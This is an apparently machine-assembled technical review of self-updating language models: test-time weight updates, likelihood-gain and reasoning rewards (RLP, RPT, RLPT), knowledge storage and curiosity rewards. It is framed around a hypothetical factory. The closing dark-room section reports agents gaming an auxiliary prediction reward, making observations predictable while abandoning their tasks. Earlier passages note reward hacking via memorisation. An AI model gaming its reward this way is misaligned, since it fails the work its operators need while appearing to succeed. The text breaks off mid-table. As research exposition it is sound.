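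Scoring each candidate on the next segment would make memorising less rewarding. Two papers from November 2026 also use separate test material, but for a more radical kind of update. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that changes the model's weights directly, without gradients, and the change becomes permanent only if it improves results on problems the model never sees. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model edited itself in a broadly similar way and became better at unfamiliar problems. Both papers measure improvement on problems with known answers, and the factory would have to use later reports instead.

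### Deciding whether to update at all

SCoL has no option to skip a report. If its answer contains no valid layer number, the weights stay the same, but training treats the answer as a failure. *PARALLEL* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead fixes the layers and learns when and how strongly to update. For each training example, a small separate network chooses whether to skip it, make a light update or make a strong one. These actions multiply the learning rate by 0, by an adjustable fraction that starts at 0.5, or by 1, respectively. A budget limits the sum of the multipliers to 30% of what it would be if every example got a strong update.

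The small network learns from the reward

r = (loss before − loss after) + 0.30 × (accuracy after − accuracy before) − 0.14w − 0.40P,

where the loss and accuracy are per token of the correct answer, w is the multiplier, and P measures how far spending is ahead of schedule. The first term is a likelihood gain, again on the example the model has just trained on. The term 0.14w acts as a price. If spending is on schedule and accuracy doesn't change, a strong update has to lower the loss by more than 0.14 nats per token to be better than skipping.

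On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% without training, 58.4% with an update on every example and 56.9% with PARALLEL. PARALLEL therefore achieved most of the gain with 30% of the updating. But full-strength updates on a random 30% of the examples reached 54.5%, so the learned decisions added only 2.4 points, or 28 more correct answers out of 1,172. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, random selection scored slightly higher than PARALLEL (54.4% against 54.0%), and the two methods scored almost the same on news summaries. As with the choice of layers, much of the benefit came from training less rather than from choosing well.

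Yoon and colleagues give their network the correct answer before it decides, and all their experiments used labeled examples. The reward would also work for unlabeled maintenance reports. The network might learn to skip reports that consist mostly of standard headings, but it might equally learn to use its limited updates on new serial numbers. PARALLEL also has no forgetting term, so the factory would have to add one.

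## Checking whether better prediction gives usable knowledge

TLM depends on the assumption that a model that predicts a question better will also answer it better, and SCoL's likelihood reward depends on a similar assumption about documents. A direct way to test this is to update a model on a document, confirm that it now predicts the text better, and then ask it about a part of the document that is no longer in its context. Saka ran this test in October 2026 on several recent open models.

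The procedure is a form of dynamic evaluation that takes little compute. The model reads a document in chunks of 128 tokens, with a context of at most about 2,000 tokens. After its predictions for a chunk are scored, it takes one gradient step on that chunk. The step changes one matrix per layer in the last quarter of the layers, and these matrices return to their original values before the next document. The model is not trained beforehand to make use of such updates. On books of 32,000 tokens, the loss fell as follows.

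| Model | Attention | Fall in loss, nats per token | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Standard | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 0.019 | 0.8% |

A hybrid model replaces standard attention in three of every four layers with a small matrix, which it updates after each token using a rule close to a gradient step. Saka infers that most of the adaptation has already happened through these updates. That would explain the results in the table, but the comparison includes only two hybrid models.

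Updating the model's weights reduced loss more than giving it more of the book did. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats per token with only the last 2,000 tokens as context, 3.091 with all 32,000, and 2.922 with the last 2,000 and weight updates.

### Asking about the rest of the document

Saka then asked questions under three conditions. In the first, the unchanged model had the whole document in its prompt. In the second, it had only the last 2,000 tokens. In the third, the model had updated its weights on the whole document but again had only the last 2,000 tokens in its prompt. If the weights had stored the rest of the document, the third score should have risen above the second, towards the first.

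| Test | Model | Whole document | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 27B hybrid | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 4B standard | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 4B standard | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 27B hybrid | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 4B standard | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
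| Subject of a court case | 27B hybrid | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

RULER and BABILong mostly test whether a model can find and use facts planted in long filler text. Updating recovered almost none of the lost accuracy on them. In Saka's twelve comparisons, it changed accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction, and by about zero on average. Each test had about 100 questions, so one comparison could easily fail to show a gain of a few points, but it is unlikely that all twelve would.

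The 27B results are weaker evidence than the 4B results, because the 27B model's loss on books hardly fell and there was little reason to expect its weights to hold the document. Updating lowered the 4B model's loss on books by 8%, but it still recovered nothing. The benchmark runs also made few updates, about eight for a 4,000-token document split into 512-token chunks.

Still, the two measures rank the methods in opposite order. A factory that chose by loss would update the weights instead of keeping the reports in the prompt, and the engineer would get worse answers.

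Saka also tested whether taking larger steps on surprising text helps, which is the principle behind TLM's question weights. At the same base learning rate, constant steps lowered the loss by 0.171 nats and surprise-weighted steps lowered it by 0.144. The weighting roughly halved the average step. Judging from the other runs, constant steps of half the size would also have lowered the loss by about 0.14, so emphasising surprising text seems to have added nothing. The most surprising tokens in court opinions were docket numbers, which are comparable to the factory's serial numbers.

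### Writing single facts into the weights

One step may be too small to store a fact, so Saka also trained models repeatedly on individual statements. After one step on a new fact, the 4B model correctly answered a reworded question about it 3% of the time, the same as before training. After 20 passes at ten times the learning rate, it correctly answered the training question every time and a reworded one half the time. With the fact in its prompt, it answered correctly 83% of the time.

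The layout of the question mattered even more. The 27B model learned 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. When tested in the same layout, it answered 78% of reworded questions correctly, compared with 53% with the fact in its prompt. In the chat format people normally use, it answered 30% correctly, compared with 80% with the fact in its prompt. Using the exact training wording made no difference. The training had mainly taught the model to complete a particular pattern of text.

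The training also lowered the 4B model's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, from 0.865 to 0.485 after it had learned 30 facts in a row. Of the 38 points lost, 24 came from answers that lacked the marker the scoring program looks for. The other 14 reflected worse reasoning, since a more lenient scorer also recorded a fall, from 0.86 to 0.72. Even after this training, the model could answer only 23% of reworded questions about the 30 facts. Training at a fifth of the learning rate reduced that to 10% and still lowered the lenient score by 11 points. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed, so anyone monitoring only MMLU would have missed the problem.

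*Beyond Perplexity* includes a smaller experiment with the same outcome. One LoRA step on an invented fact raised the probability of the right answer in Qwen3 models of three sizes, but none of them produced that answer when asked an open question. An update that raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 improves its log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, but the model will still almost always write something else.

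### Why the updates favour vocabulary and style

Saka's explanation is that the steps shift the model's output towards the document's vocabulary, names and style, whereas retrieving a fact requires a link to it from a particular question. The arithmetic of a single step supports this.

Let z_t be the input to one of the updated matrices at position t of a report, and δ_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. A step of size η adds −η Σ δ_t z_tᵀ to the matrix. If the matrix later receives the input q while the model reads a question, its output changes by

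−η Σ δ_t (z_t · q).

Each term pushes the output towards the word that followed position t in the report, with strength z_t · q, which measures how similar the question is to that position.

In an invented example, the report names the failed pump ("seven") once, at a position whose similarity to the engineer's question is 1. The word "valve" follows 200 other positions, each with a similarity of 0.05. The total push is then 1 towards "seven" and 10 towards "valve". The update helps the model predict the report, and loss falls because common words like "valve" make up much of the text, but it does little to help the model name the pump. For that, the question would have to resemble the one relevant position far more than all the others combined, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

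### Facts that a model has stored but cannot use

Small steps can't fully explain the failure, because thorough training can fail in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with six facts such as birthplace and employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

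After 540 passes over the biographies, one model could predict the first word of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when each person had only one biography, its average accuracy on questions about the other half of the people was 9.7%. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always directly followed the name. Five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, raised the average to 96.6%.

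To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned to produce the employer after the birth date, university and other details in their usual order. With five varied biographies, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name, which is the only cue a question provides.

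A maintenance report resembles the single biography because it states each repair once, in a standard order. Rewriting it in several ways before training requires no labels, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that even a small model can do the rewriting. In the SEAL experiments, rewriting the passages in several ways also helped, even before any reinforcement learning. Models already trained on a lot of varied text may need less rewriting, since varying the text about some people in the biography experiments also improved answers about the others.

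*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained larger pretrained models on documents about invented events. Training on plain lists of facts brought the loss on those lists close to zero but improved the models' answers least. Training on documents in several styles, such as news articles and blog posts, improved the answers more. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the models also saw each list more often, which may account for part of the difference.

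Paraphrasing a fact is not enough if every paraphrase presents it in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For reversed questions, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Showing them other facts in both orders didn't help. They could answer reversed questions when the fact was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference but had not stored the fact in a form that allowed it.

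The engineer's question, "Which pumps failed?", goes from the failure to the pump, but a report that begins "Pump seven failed again" goes from the pump to the failure. An update could make the word "seven" much more likely after "Pump" without making the question easier to answer. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own experiment, where joint training on 100 passages did not improve the answers. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. For a factory, it would be simpler to put the failure first in some of the rewritten reports.

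### Distilling the model's own judgments

Saka had more success with a different training target. The task was to decide whether triples of whole numbers fitted a hidden rule. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random triple that fits the rule higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. After 20 training passes over a sentence stating the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but scored 0.50, compared with 0.85 when the rule was in its prompt.

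The alternative was distillation. With the rule in its prompt, the model judged a set of new triples. Training then adjusted a LoRA adapter until the model gave the same judgments without the rule. Over 100 games, each with its own hidden rule, the results were:

| Model | Without the rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule distilled into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
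| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The model's ability to follow a different rule given in the prompt fell by only one or two points. In a separate check on an 8B model, distilling a rule changed the GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points, even though it moved the weights further than training on the 30 facts had moved the 4B model's weights. The damage to math performance therefore depended more on what the training taught than on how far the weights moved.

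Distillation uses practice questions to train the model's responses directly, which training on plain text doesn't do. But it can't teach the model more than the prompt does. On a legal task where examples in the prompt didn't help, distilling the model's own judgments lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.690 to 0.655. With 1,024 correct labels, accuracy rose to 0.775.

One rule that applies to hundreds of triples is also much easier to practise than ninety reports of separate repairs. The self-distillation experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues is closer to the factory's problem because it taught a model the contents of Wikipedia articles, and it did so far better than training on the articles alone. The factory's model could write and answer questions with a report in its prompt, then learn to give the same answers without the report. This would need no labels, but the model would learn any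 mistake it made in reading the report.

### Models trained to use their updates

Saka's models were not trained to use what a gradient step stores in their weights, but other researchers have trained models to do this. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model updates itself on every training text as it will in use, and the outer training minimises the loss after those updates. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, attends to the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights every 1,000 tokens. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted better than a comparable model that could attend to the whole text.

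Its retrieval was no better than if it had never updated. The table shows how often each model could repeat a number planted in a long text.

| Length of text | Share inside an 8,000-token window | Window only | Window and updates | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

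The updating model scores almost exactly what it would if it found the number only when it lay inside the window. According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, this is because compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant. These results show no retrieval gains, although Saka lists the method among those that have them. Training the model in advance made its predictions much better but did not make the planted number easier to recover, so the gap between prediction and retrieval is not just a result of using models that weren't trained in advance.

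Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, did improve retrieval. They update the same kind of matrix as Saka, but each update ties the matrix's input at one position to a learned mixture of the tokens that follow. They also proved that such an update makes the right word more likely when an earlier cue reappears, provided that the new input resembles the input at the original position and that the other positions' terms in the sum above cancel out on average. Training in advance may bring a model closer to these conditions. The proof covers the cue "pump" followed again by "seven", but not a question that uses different words.

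In 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with a limited window, updating raised the RULER score from 14.8% to 28.3% at 4,000 tokens and from 9.9% to 26.8% at 8,000. Models of the same size that could attend to the whole text scored 45.8% and 38.1%, so updating closed 44% and 60% of the gap. At 16,000 tokens, twice the training length, updating added only 2.5 points. The scores are averages over several kinds of task, so they don't show how much of the gain came from finding planted facts.

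Feng and colleagues also added the method to an existing 4B model, using about 35 billion tokens of further training. Compared with the same training without updates, the method raised RULER accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. Here the model still had the whole text in its prompt, so the updates helped it use information that was already available.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* reports that the same method did not improve on the released models when given the same data and compute as the paper's own method. The paper's own method gained 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because Feng and colleagues compared their model with one given equal further training rather than with the released version.

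The most encouraging retrieval result comes from a newer paper, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026). Its models, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, repeated a planted number more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training. Retrieving a planted number is an easy test, but the end-to-end method failed it.

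These methods are not ready for the factory. Feng and colleagues reset the updated matrices at the end of each document, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* restores them after each answer, so neither method has to retain information about a repair for three months. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that updating on a long document helps only if the chosen passages contain evidence relevant to the question. Its model picks those passages after reading the question, but the factory's model would have to update before the engineer asks one.

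### How this fits with SCoL's result

SCoL also answered without the document in its prompt, and on the shorter LongBench v2 documents it scored 9.8 points higher than the original model. Part of the explanation may be the number of gradient steps. Saka's benchmark runs took four steps on a segment of 2,048 tokens. Wang and colleagues split the same amount of text into pieces of 128 tokens and went over it ten times, taking one step per piece, for a total of 160 steps. Their method is closer to Saka's experiment with 20 passes over each fact, where the model stored something but became much worse at mathematics. SCoL may have the same problem.

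The result may also be partly luck. When Saka first tried LongBench v2, with 60 questions, updating appeared to recover 5 points, or three questions. A second run with 149 questions and a different random seed found a gain of only 1.3 points, or two questions. SCoL's gain of 9.8 points on 40 documents amounts to about four questions.

Some of the gain could also be unrelated to the document's contents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on invented events improved multiple-choice answers about those events only slightly more than answers about events left out of training. The models had apparently learned something about how such documents and their answers are usually written. LongBench v2 is also a multiple-choice test. Updating SCoL on one document and asking it about another would show how much of its gain comes from this effect.

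### A test with planted facts

The factory doesn't have to wait three months to find out whether its own updates store anything useful. It can invent facts, so that it knows the answers, and run the test on copies of the model:

1. Take about 100 old reports and insert one invented event into each, such as a new seal on a pump that does not exist.
2. Write three questions about each event: one in the report's own words, one reworded, and one that runs from the repair to the pump. Ask them in the format the engineer will use, and drop any that the original model can answer without the report.
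3. Update one copy on these reports, using exactly the same procedure as in service, and record the likelihood gain. Update a second copy on the same reports with different invented events.
4. Ask both copies the questions without the reports. Also ask the original model with the relevant report in its prompt.
5. Ask the first copy again after updating it on another month of old reports, and test it on some unrelated tasks before and after.

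If the first copy's accuracy is U, the second copy's is C, and the accuracy with the report in the prompt is P, the share of the report's value stored in the weights is (U − C)/(P − C). When U = 17%, C = 10% and P = 80%, that share is 10%. Subtracting C removes any gain from learning the style of the reports.

Small tests can mislead, as the LongBench v2 runs did. Suppose only one of the two copies answers correctly on 20% of questions. The factory then needs about 76 events for a true advantage of 10 points to equal two standard errors, and about 316 for an advantage of 5 points. Three questions about the same event don't count as three independent trials.

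*Beyond Perplexity* recommends most of these checks and two others. The first is to give the model a later report that corrects an earlier one and see which version it repeats. The second is to compare the updated model with ordinary search over the stored reports. If search answers more questions, the factory should keep its facts in files and put the relevant ones in the prompt, as Saka also advises.

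To judge whether likelihood gain is a good reward, the factory should repeat the test with several update settings, such as different layers, learning rates and numbers of passes, and with rewritten reports as well as the originals. It should measure every gain on the original reports so that the gains are comparable. If the updated models with the largest gains don't also answer the most questions, the factory should not use likelihood gain to decide which updates to keep.

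## Rewarding reasoning that makes the text easier to predict

Likelihood gain scores a change to the weights, and a similar comparison can score reasoning. Before predicting the next word of a report, a model can write out its reasoning, usually called a chain of thought. The reasoning is rewarded if including it in the prompt makes the actual next word more probable, so nobody has to grade it.

Suppose a report reads "Pump seven leaked again, so the crew replaced the", and the next word is "seal". Before writing any reasoning, the model gives "seal" a probability of 0.20. It then writes the thought that repeated leaks usually come from a worn seal. With this thought in its prompt, the probability rises to 0.30.

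### The reward in RLP

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, built a training method on this comparison. If x is the text so far, c the thought and y the next token, the reward is

r(c) = log p(y | x, c) − log p̄(y | x),

where p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly updated copy that doesn't see the thought. If the copy gives "seal" a probability of 0.20, the reward is log(0.30/0.20), or 0.405 nats. A thought that lowered the probability to 0.10 would earn −0.693.

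After every training step, each weight in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's. If the model stopped changing, the copy would take about 693 steps to close half the distance to it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would become too different from the model for a fair comparison, while a copy that closely followed the model would push the reward towards zero.

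The reward for a single word is partly luck, since reports that begin the same way can continue differently. Let q(y) be the true probability of each next word. The average reward for a thought is then

Σ q(y) log p(y | x, c) − Σ q(y) log p̄(y | x) = H(q, p̄) − H(q, p),

where H(q, p) = −Σ q(y) log p(y) is the cross-entropy, or the average loss of someone who predicts with p when the words really follow q. The average reward is therefore exactly the amount by which the current model with the thought has a lower loss than the copy without it. In this invented example, the crew replaces the seal half the time and the valve half the time:

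| Next word | True probability | Copy, no thought | Model with thought | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.405 |
| valve | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.105 |

The average reward is 0.150 nats, and the average loss falls by the same amount, from 1.263 to 1.113. A thought that gave "seal" as the answer, raising its probability to 0.90 and cutting that of "valve" to 0.01, would earn 1.504 when right and −3.689 when wrong. Its average reward would be −1.09, because the logarithm heavily penalizes unjustified confidence.

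This only works if the model writes the thought before it sees the next word. Otherwise it could copy the word into the thought.

The model writes 16 thoughts for the same position, and training compares each thought's reward with the group's average. It then raises the probability of thoughts with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of those below average. There is no ordinary prediction loss, so the weights are updated only through the thought tokens.

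Subtracting the group's average also cancels the copy's score, which is the same for all 16 thoughts. If one thought gives "seal" a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.10, their rewards differ by 1.10 nats whatever the copy predicted. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the copy with helping to prevent reward hacking, but in their published algorithm it cannot affect the weights. It only lets the researchers check whether thinking beats not thinking. If all 16 thoughts make the prediction worse, training still reinforces the least harmful one. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the average reward still rises, but the model gets no signal that it would have done better without a thought.

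### What RLP achieved

The main tests used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction training. The table shows its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks after training on a collection of reasoning texts.

| Training | Amount of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.2% |
| Ordinary prediction loss, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Ordinary prediction loss, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
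| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

RLP did almost as well on academic papers, with 41.7%, so it doesn't depend on text written as questions and answers.

The results of a longer run on a mixture of a billion tokens are less clear. RLP averaged 38.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, only slightly above ordinary training's 36.9%. (The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of five scores by six.) Most of RLP's overall lead came from science, where ordinary training had made the model worse. After both models went through the same instruction training and reinforcement learning, the overall lead shrank from about 5 points to a little under 3. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on a larger scale. RLP raised its average from 42.8% to 61.3%, but after identical later training it led by only 68.1% to 65.3%. Much of the early gain probably came from something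 the later training also teaches, such as working through a problem before answering.

RLP could reward every token, but in these experiments it rewarded one random token per document. The model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it may generate 32,768 tokens to learn from predicting one. Shorter thoughts take less compute, but when Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited them to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5%, far below the model's score before RLP.

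None of the benchmarks tested knowledge of the training text's contents. Rewarding one word per report would teach the factory's model very little about pump seven, though it might make the model better at drawing conclusions from a report in its prompt.

### Exact matches and whole sentences

Two other methods have similar names. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), in which the model reasons and then commits to a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. A thought that raises the probability of the correct word, "seal", from 0.20 to 0.30 gets no reward if the model still answers "valve".

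Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions much less accurate. On the hardest tokens, it was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 23.8%, so most of the gain was recovering what reasoning had lost. The model also improved from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on graduate-level questions.

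Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP and RPT on their 1.7-billion-parameter model. When both methods rewarded the same number of tokens, RLP scored 46.0% in mathematics and 38.8% in science, while RPT scored 36.7% and 34.4%, about the same as with no training. When both read the same text and RPT rewarded many more tokens, RLP led by only 2.1 points in mathematics and 1.2 in science. Both comparisons tested RPT on a model it wasn't designed for. A base model probably guesses hard tokens correctly so rarely that whole groups of attempts earn 0, which leaves nothing to learn from.

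Exact matching does not work for whole sentences, because two sentences such as "the crew fitted a new seal" and "they replaced the seal" can mean much the same thing but share few words. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards predictions that have the right meaning. In its method, RLPT, the model predicts either the next sentence or a missing sentence between two known passages. A separate language model acts as the judge, comparing the prediction with the real text and scoring it 1 or 0. RLPT needs no human labels, but because it relies on this judge, its reward is not intrinsic in the sense used here, and the judge's mistakes matter as much as those of any other noisy checker.

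At first, the judge accepted only predictions that meant the same as the next sentence. Training brought little improvement, partly because the model often predicted several sentences' worth of material at once. Li and colleagues then gave the judge several of the following sentences and told it to accept any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage. Training became more stable and the results improved.

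| Method | What earns a reward | Separate judge | Starting model | Example of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | A higher log-probability for the next token | No | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 34.2% to 43.4% on mathematics and science |
| RPT | An exact match with the next text | No | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro |
| RLPT | A sentence with the right meaning | Yes | Qwen3-4B-Base after instruction training | 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro |

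RLPT's results are harder to interpret than RLP's. Li and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary training on the same text, and their data included selected mathematics questions and answers as well as web text. Their largest gain on a general benchmark was on GPQA-Diamond's four-option science questions, where a small Llama model improved from 16.7% to 28.3%. Random guessing would average 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to give its answers in a usable form. The gains for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model are more convincing, including a rise from 20.6% to 27.2% on a difficult mathematics competition.

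Newer methods change how predictions are compared with the real text or where the reasoning happens. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compares the model's internal representations of several predicted tokens with those of the real tokens, so predictions can earn partial credit without a judge. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT's idea to models that repeatedly refine an internal state instead of writing out their thoughts.

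### When the thoughts disappear

RLP scores a thought on a single token. The evidence so far is discouraging for scoring it on all the rest of the report instead. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded thoughts by the log-probability of a reference answer, while also training the model directly on that answer. The answers ranged from short mathematical results to long proofs.

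The method worked well for short answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 43.3% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 42.7% after exact-match training. Its perplexity on the correct answers was 2.2, compared with 13.9 after exact-match training and 2.6 after ordinary training without thoughts. Exact-match rewards barely differ between a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and one that gives it zero, so they do little to stop a model from being confidently wrong.

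For long proofs, the thoughts shrank from 474 tokens to 9, which is little more than the formatting around an empty thought. Perplexity fell to 3.04, the same as with ordinary training without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained model already predicted answers better after shorter thoughts, so training rewarded shorter ones. The thoughts later grew back for short answers but not for proofs. Penalising short thoughts kept them long but made the predictions worse. Much longer training may help, since an earlier study that used about ten times as much training eventually got better results than the ordinary method on long answers.

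A maintenance report is more like the proofs than the short answers, because most of its words follow from grammar or the standard layout and a thought about the leak can help predict only a few of them. Models trained with RLP may keep producing thoughts because RLP scores one token and leaves out direct training on the text, but nobody has tested either explanation separately.

### Choosing what to read

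In all of these methods, the text is fixed, so a thought can change the model's prediction of the next word but not the word itself. The model can earn more reward only by predicting better. A model that can choose its own data can also raise its reward by choosing different data.

Suppose the factory's model can subscribe to one of three feeds. The table gives invented losses, in nats per token, on new entries from each feed before and after the model trains on one day of that feed.

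| Feed | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial numbers | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| "All systems normal", every minute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Repair notes | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

A reward for prediction error favours the serial numbers because they remain unpredictable, just as Schmidhuber's first curious agent would keep watching white noise. A reward for accurate prediction favours the message that never changes. Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement in prediction, known as learning progress, favours the repair notes. Once the model has learned what it can from them, the improvement falls to zero and another feed earns more reward.

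Like likelihood gain, learning progress can reward memorisation. It also requires a training update for each observation scored, so a program that has to score thousands of observations needs a lot of compute.

### Curiosity without weight updates

A large model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, after reading twenty repair notes, it predicts the next one better. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether this kind of learning could replace weight updates. A frozen model predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and its probabilities determine the reward for a separate policy that chooses what to observe.

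Elmoznino and colleagues use information gain as the standard of comparison. It measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the hidden rules of the environment. Suppose a valve either always sticks or never does, with equal probability. The first test of the valve and the flip of a fair coin both have outcomes with a probability of 0.5, so each gives a surprise of −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. But after one test, the result of repeating it is certain, so the test has an information gain of 0.69 nats, while the coin flip has none. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the average surprise equals the information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the rules were known. An agent rewarded for surprise is drawn to noise because of this remaining randomness.

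They propose a different reward, which compares how well the model predicts all later observations with the current one in its prompt and with it masked out. On average, this reward equals

information gain + carry-over − unused information.

Carry-over is information in the current observation that helps predict the next one even when the rules are already known. High pressure in a pump now makes high pressure likely a minute later, even for someone who knows exactly how the pump works, so the reward credits the observation even when the learner gains no lasting knowledge from it. Unused information is information about the rules that is in the current observation but isn't reflected in later ones. Unlike carry-over, it shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer.

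No reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities can equal the information gain, on average, in every environment where each state depends partly on the previous one and partly on chance. This is true even if the model's predictions are the best possible given what it has seen. The proof uses two environments that are similar enough to produce the same average reward but have different information gains. However, a reward that doesn't always match the information gain could still lead to good choices.

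The positive result applies to separate trials, where an outcome depends on the chosen action and the hidden rules but not on the previous outcome. Carry-over is then zero, so the masking reward approaches the information gain from below as the sequence gets longer. Learning progress can then also be computed without updating the weights, because the model only has to predict what would happen if the same test were repeated, as in the valve example. On average, the learning-progress reward is never below the information gain, and the difference disappears only as the model runs out of things to learn.

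The experiments used three tasks with separate trials, and a transformer trained in advance on simulated examples of each. One task was to estimate an unknown function from measurements that were much noisier in some places than in others. A policy rewarded for surprise did worse than one that chose where to measure at random, while policies trained with learning progress or the masking reward did as well as one trained directly for the task. The other tasks were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a puzzle about how potions transform stones. Rewarding surprise worked well in both at first. When the researchers made some of the results random, it again did worse than random choice, while the other two rewards still worked.

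These experiments support the positive theorem, but they don't show how much harm carry-over would do in practice, because none of the tasks has any. The factory's reports do have carry-over, since a pump that is overheating on Monday is often still overheating on Tuesday. A general language model is also a less reliable predictor than one trained on the exact task, as Elmoznino and colleagues point out.

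### The dark room

The attraction to monotony is called the dark-room problem, after an old objection to the theory that brains try to minimise surprise. The objection is that if they did, an animal would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, produced something very similar in language-model agents.

The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. At each step, the agent also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible, and a program checked the predictions. The extra reward for each step was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an attempt, while completing the task earned 10, so the extra reward looks too small to matter.

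With the usual training method, this reward reduced the agents' success to zero or almost zero for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Prediction accuracy rose to 100%, but the agents used all 50 available steps without completing anything.

The cause was a standard step in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. GRPO turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so small differences strongly affect training. Making the rewards ten times smaller shrinks the standard deviation equally, so the result is the same. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents collapsed with all three. The more an agent stuck to predictable situations,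 the more often all its attempts failed, and so the more the prediction reward dominated.

The table shows the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 tasks.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
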